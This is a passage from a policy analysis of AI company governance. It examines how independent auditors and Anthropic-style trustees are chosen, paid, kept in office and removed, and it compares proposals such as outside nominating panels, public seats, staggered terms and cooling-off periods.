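A company can also influence an audit by limiting what it covers. The Justice Department and the British regulators set the scope themselves. Under the accord, the company and the auditor presumably negotiate the scope, within a broad instruction to check whether the controls work. An honest auditor could then give a favourable report on the controls it examined while the most serious risk was outside the audit's scope.

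Competition among auditors may lower standards further. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary tagged with the name of another audit firm, A-LIGN, warns that careful auditors need protection from competitors who undercut them. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) suggests that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

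The board committee could be a useful check if it hired and dismissed the auditor. American law has required this for the financial auditors of listed companies since 2002. A listed company must also tell investors when its auditor leaves and disclose certain disagreements it had with the auditor. The accord requires the committee to oversee auditors and receive their reports, but its published terms don't say that only the committee can hire them or require a company to announce a dismissal. The companies also differ in who chooses their directors. A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, while Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can decide who sits on its board.

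Anthropic has disclosed more about its evaluators than the accord requires. It named METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and said that evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess. METR will publish its results. Using several evaluators also makes it easier to notice if one is unusually lenient.

The arrangement with Accenture is more awkward. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture also sells services based on Claude, so a damaging report could hurt its own business. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but the managers who run the partnership may care a great deal about keeping it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*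 that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

Shared funding would stop an auditor's fee from depending on one company, but the company could still choose the auditor or cut off its access. It could do the same to evaluators who take no money, since they can't do their work without access to the models.

The timetable makes a careful search unlikely. The companies had four weeks from the December meeting to hire an auditor, although they had known about the commitment since September. Many will probably choose firms they already work with. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The independent board committees will only "aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review whether their companies have complied.

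## Which appointment and term rules have been proposed for AI companies?

Most proposals for overseeing AI companies would protect overseers once they are in office but don't specify who should choose them. Researchers have suggested fixed terms, removal only for serious reasons, pooled funding and cooling-off periods. Few have suggested that someone outside the company should appoint the overseers, and nobody has tried such a rule on a trust like Anthropic's.

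### Letting the board choose its later members

Schuett and colleagues discuss how to choose an ethics board's first members separately from how to choose later ones. A company's directors can appoint the first members, as Axon's did, or set up a formation committee to do it. Schuett and colleagues lean towards a committee, because the task takes time and expertise and a bad choice can lead to the board's closure, as it did at Google. This argument is about competence more than independence, because the company still picks the committee.

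Under one proposal, the board would choose its own members after the first appointments, because the company could otherwise change the board's direction over time. The company and the public could still suggest names. This rule would not remove a first majority that is sympathetic to the company.

Schuett and colleagues argue that a member should be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never for a decision the member made. They mention fixed terms but recommend no length or renewal rule. They also warn that one conflict of interest matters more on a small board. By their count, most AI ethics boards have between 10 and 20 members, while Anthropic's trust has five seats.

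### Who can remove an overseer, and who pays?

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes two kinds of overseer. One is a supervisor inside each AI company who has an employee's access and can stop certain actions, such as the release of a model above a set level of capability. The other is a small independent body that would read companies' public answers about who can stop a dangerous decision. It would publish its view of whether those answers are good enough, but could not stop anything itself.

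The paper includes a term sheet for this second body, which would have five to seven members. They would come from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. No company or fund under review would get a seat. Members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove a member. Levies on AI companies and large investors would fund the body, with no contributor providing more than 20% of its funding.

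That cap means the body needs at least five contributors, and no company can withhold more than a fifth of the budget because it dislikes a judgement. But AI companies could still together provide most of the money, and they might all prefer lenient judgements.

Under the term sheet, independence depends on who can remove a member and who pays them. The document does not specify who appoints the members or whether they can serve again. If the contributors made the appointments, the rules on pay and removal would protect people the industry had picked. The three-year term is also fairly short. On a five-member body with evenly staggered terms, a majority of the seats would open within 1.2 to 1.8 years.

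Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose a cooling-off period before supervisors inside companies can join the company's payroll. They cite fifty older checks on power, from football referees to the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, but call these illustrations rather than evidence. Three of the four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

### Proposals for company boards and public commissions

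*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) covers AI systems that a company uses internally, perhaps long before the public can. It proposes a board that would make the final decision on this use. In one version, the company appoints independent experts, possibly from an outside board it already has. These experts might learn about a dangerous system earlier than most overseers do, but the company would choose every member.

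*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would give the public a much larger role through a government commission that authorises private organisations to regulate AI companies. Some commissioners would be officials, such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress and the president would appoint the others, ideally from outside government. The proposal does not cover trusts, but a trust could divide appointments among several public bodies in the same way.

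Scholars who responded to Anthropic's IPO have mostly offered criticism rather than new appointment rules. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, argues that Anthropic's governance can protect its promises but can't fulfil them alone. He thinks the company is weakest on monitoring, because insiders at failing companies have often known about problems well before outsiders. Better trustee selection would not by itself give trustees the information those insiders have.

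### Four changes to a five-seat trust

Suppose a trust elects most of an AI company's directors. The trust's five trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, serve renewable one-year terms and can take a job at the company as soon as they leave. The table compares four possible changes to these rules.

| Change | Company influence it closes | What it leaves open | Main cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
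| An outside panel nominates trustees | Informal influence over whom trustees recruit | The first trustees; the choice of panel | Slower appointments | Analogy with Thomson Reuters and press regulation |
| A public body fills one seat | Influence over who holds that seat | The other four seats | Political interference | Analogy with the Carlsberg Foundation |
| Single staggered terms of five years or more | Pressure through renewal | Who gets a seat; later jobs | Bad trustees stay longer | Tested on judges, but not on trustees |
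| A two-year cooling-off period | Offers of a job soon after leaving | Gifts to trustees' organisations; jobs at business partners | Fewer candidates | Analogy with rules for auditors |

A nominating panel may change very little if it submits long lists of names. Suppose half of all qualified candidates and a majority of the voting trustees sympathise with the company, and the panel picks names at random. A list of three then has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of including at least one sympathiser, whom the majority can elect. If the panel offers one name and the trustees can reject it only for a conflict of interest, the chance that the new trustee is a sympathiser falls to 50%.

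If the company chooses the panel, it regains much of the influence it was supposed to lose. Universities, courts and professional bodies could each name a member instead, but such a panel might meet rarely. Anthropic's trust already has trouble filling its seats, so the panel would need a deadline for filling vacancies.

A trustee chosen by a public body would decide a vote only when the other four split evenly. If each of the four independently has a one in five chance of opposing the company, this happens in about 15% of votes (6 × 0.2² × 0.8²). The seat may be more useful for letting an outsider ask for documents and record a dissent. The outsider can do this without needing the other trustees' support to stay, provided those trustees have no say in the appointment or removal.

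The strongest evidence for single terms comes from the European judges who could no longer be reappointed. But governments had controlled those judges' renewal, whereas in this example the other trustees control it. A single term would therefore help only to the extent that the other trustees defer to the company.

Long terms also do little for independence if trustees leave early. None of the five trustees who have left Anthropic's trust served a full three years. To stagger five-year terms from the start, a new trust would give its first trustees terms of one, two, three, four and five years. Drawing lots for these terms would stop the company from giving its favourite candidate the longest one.

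The simplest change to draft is a cooling-off period, which would bar trustees from joining the company's staff for a set time after they leave the board. A two-year rule would have kept Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar from joining Anthropic's staff until August 2028. It would not stop one of the company's large investors from hiring a trustee. The evidence that the prospect of a later job makes overseers lenient is also mixed, as the record of American securities lawyers suggests. Still, the rule is more useful if trustees serve single terms, because they will all need to think about what they do next.

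### Pressure from founders, staff and suppliers

Anthropic's founders and employees can jointly overrule its trust, as Mowshowitz noted from the company's filing, and none of the four changes affects that power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains why employees may not reliably defend a safety mission. It calls employees "superstakeholders" when they have a large stake in the company's future profits, and also uses the term for suppliers that are investors, such as Microsoft.

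On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic reduced the influence of ordinary shareholders but remained vulnerable to people and suppliers they could not easily replace, as OpenAI's board discovered in 2023. The chapter therefore urges AI companies to look at everyone they pay in equity. For a trust, this could mean limiting the votes that employees can use against it, though those employees may include the people most worried about a model.

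The trustees' power over directors may also come too late to affect a model's release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly required managers to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. Even if independent trustees elect independent directors, those directors could hear about a release only after managers have approved it. Requiring managers to refer certain releases to the board would address this more directly than any change to the trustees' terms.

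### Can a trust find experts without industry ties?

Experts on advanced AI are already scarce, and Schuett and colleagues expect qualified candidates to be even harder to find if a board needs full-time members. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a supervisor will depend on people who have worked, or will later work, for an AI company, and they want rules that make this dependence "smaller and visible" rather than claim to remove it.

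The trust's main job is to choose directors, so not every trustee needs to be able to test a model. When it announced Ben Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the trust chose people for their expertise across many fields. The *Who Can Say No?* term sheet reserves only one seat for AI safety research. The other trustees could hire technical staff to explain the evidence.

This reply has limits, because trustees who can't judge technical advice must decide whom to trust, and managers will usually be the most convenient source. A trust could accept one or two former industry employees and keep the majority of seats for people who have not worked in the industry. A trustee's future job at the company is probably a greater concern than one that ended years ago, although an old job can leave friendships and unsold shares behind.

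### Do long terms entrench mistakes?

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that trustees may do too much as well as too little. They describe overseers as agents who answer to nobody when they elect themselves and can override investors. Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed that independent directors who chose their own successors would protect its social mission.

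The arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. Then, in July 2021, the directors had the company announce that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, it gave the licensee what it needed to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel permanently.

Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's dismissal of Altman as a second failure of this kind. They therefore defend Anthropic's original rule that a large supermajority of investors could end its trust, while accepting that it weakens the trustees' ability to pursue the mission. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes they discuss.)

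Two failures are a small sample, and the OpenAI case is debatable, since any company's board may dismiss its chief executive. The Ben & Jerry's case is stronger evidence against self-election than against long terms, because shorter terms would have removed the directors sooner only if their colleagues had wanted to replace them. An outside panel or a public seat would have brought in people less attached to the board's earlier decisions.

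Fried and Reiter weaken the usual defense of self-electing boards, which is that they have run Danish companies well for generations. They point out that the foundations behind Novo Nordisk and similar companies need profits to pay for their charitable work, so they mostly want the same thing as outside investors. A trust that may have to delay a profitable AI model has a much sharper conflict with investors.

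There is still a good case for having some way to correct a long-serving board. But Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, before the IPO shifted the power to overrule Anthropic's trust from investors towards its founders and employees. Schuett and colleagues suggest a central organisation to oversee several ethics boards. This organisation would at least not depend on one company, but it would need overseers too, since, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, every checker needs another.

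### Would a public seat bring political control?

A government can have its own reasons to want a compliant trustee. Gadinis notes that Anthropic clashed with the US government over the company's policy against using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A government-appointed trustee would have had divided loyalties in that dispute, and might have passed on confidential information even if they lacked the votes to change the policy.

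*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes to limit political interference by dividing appointments and giving its commission narrow powers, without broad authority to make rules. The equivalent on a trust would be a single public seat whose holder the appointing body could not remove before the term ended. The dismissal of the US vaccine committee in 2025 shows why protection from early removal matters.

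The public body does not have to be part of the government. A national academy could elect one trustee, much as the Danish academy of sciences elects the Carlsberg Foundation's directors. An academy has less reason than a government to care about military contracts or the next election, but some of its members may want research grants from the company.

### Why would a company accept a board it can't influence?

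Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to create a powerful external board, because it would reduce their control. Fried and Reiter make a similar prediction about trustees whom investors can't dismiss. They add that strong overseers at one or two companies may do the public little good if competitors without them build whatever the cautious companies give up.

Companies' written commitments give some support to this pessimism. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score on risk governance was only 20%. But a company that copied the best practice found at any of the twelve would have scored 75%, so companies could evidently make much stronger commitments. The scores measure what companies have promised,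 which may not match what they do.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company first publish who can stop a dangerous decision and who can overrule that person, a step it can take alone. A contract giving outsiders the power to stop certain actions would come later. It would take effect only once a set number of companies had signed, so that the first to sign would not have to slow down while its competitors carried on. They also hope that hospitals and banks will prefer suppliers whose decisions they can defend, but admit that this works only if customers ask. They expect to need a law eventually, because a company can withdraw from a contract just when it matters most.

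Companies will probably resist some of these changes more than others. At a trust like Anthropic's, limiting trustees to a single term would take no formal power from the company, because the trustees already control renewal. A cooling-off period would only stop the company from hiring a few people for a couple of years. An outside panel or a public seat could bring in a trustee whom neither the managers nor the existing trustees wanted, so a company is much less likely to accept either without pressure from a regulator, investors or its own staff.
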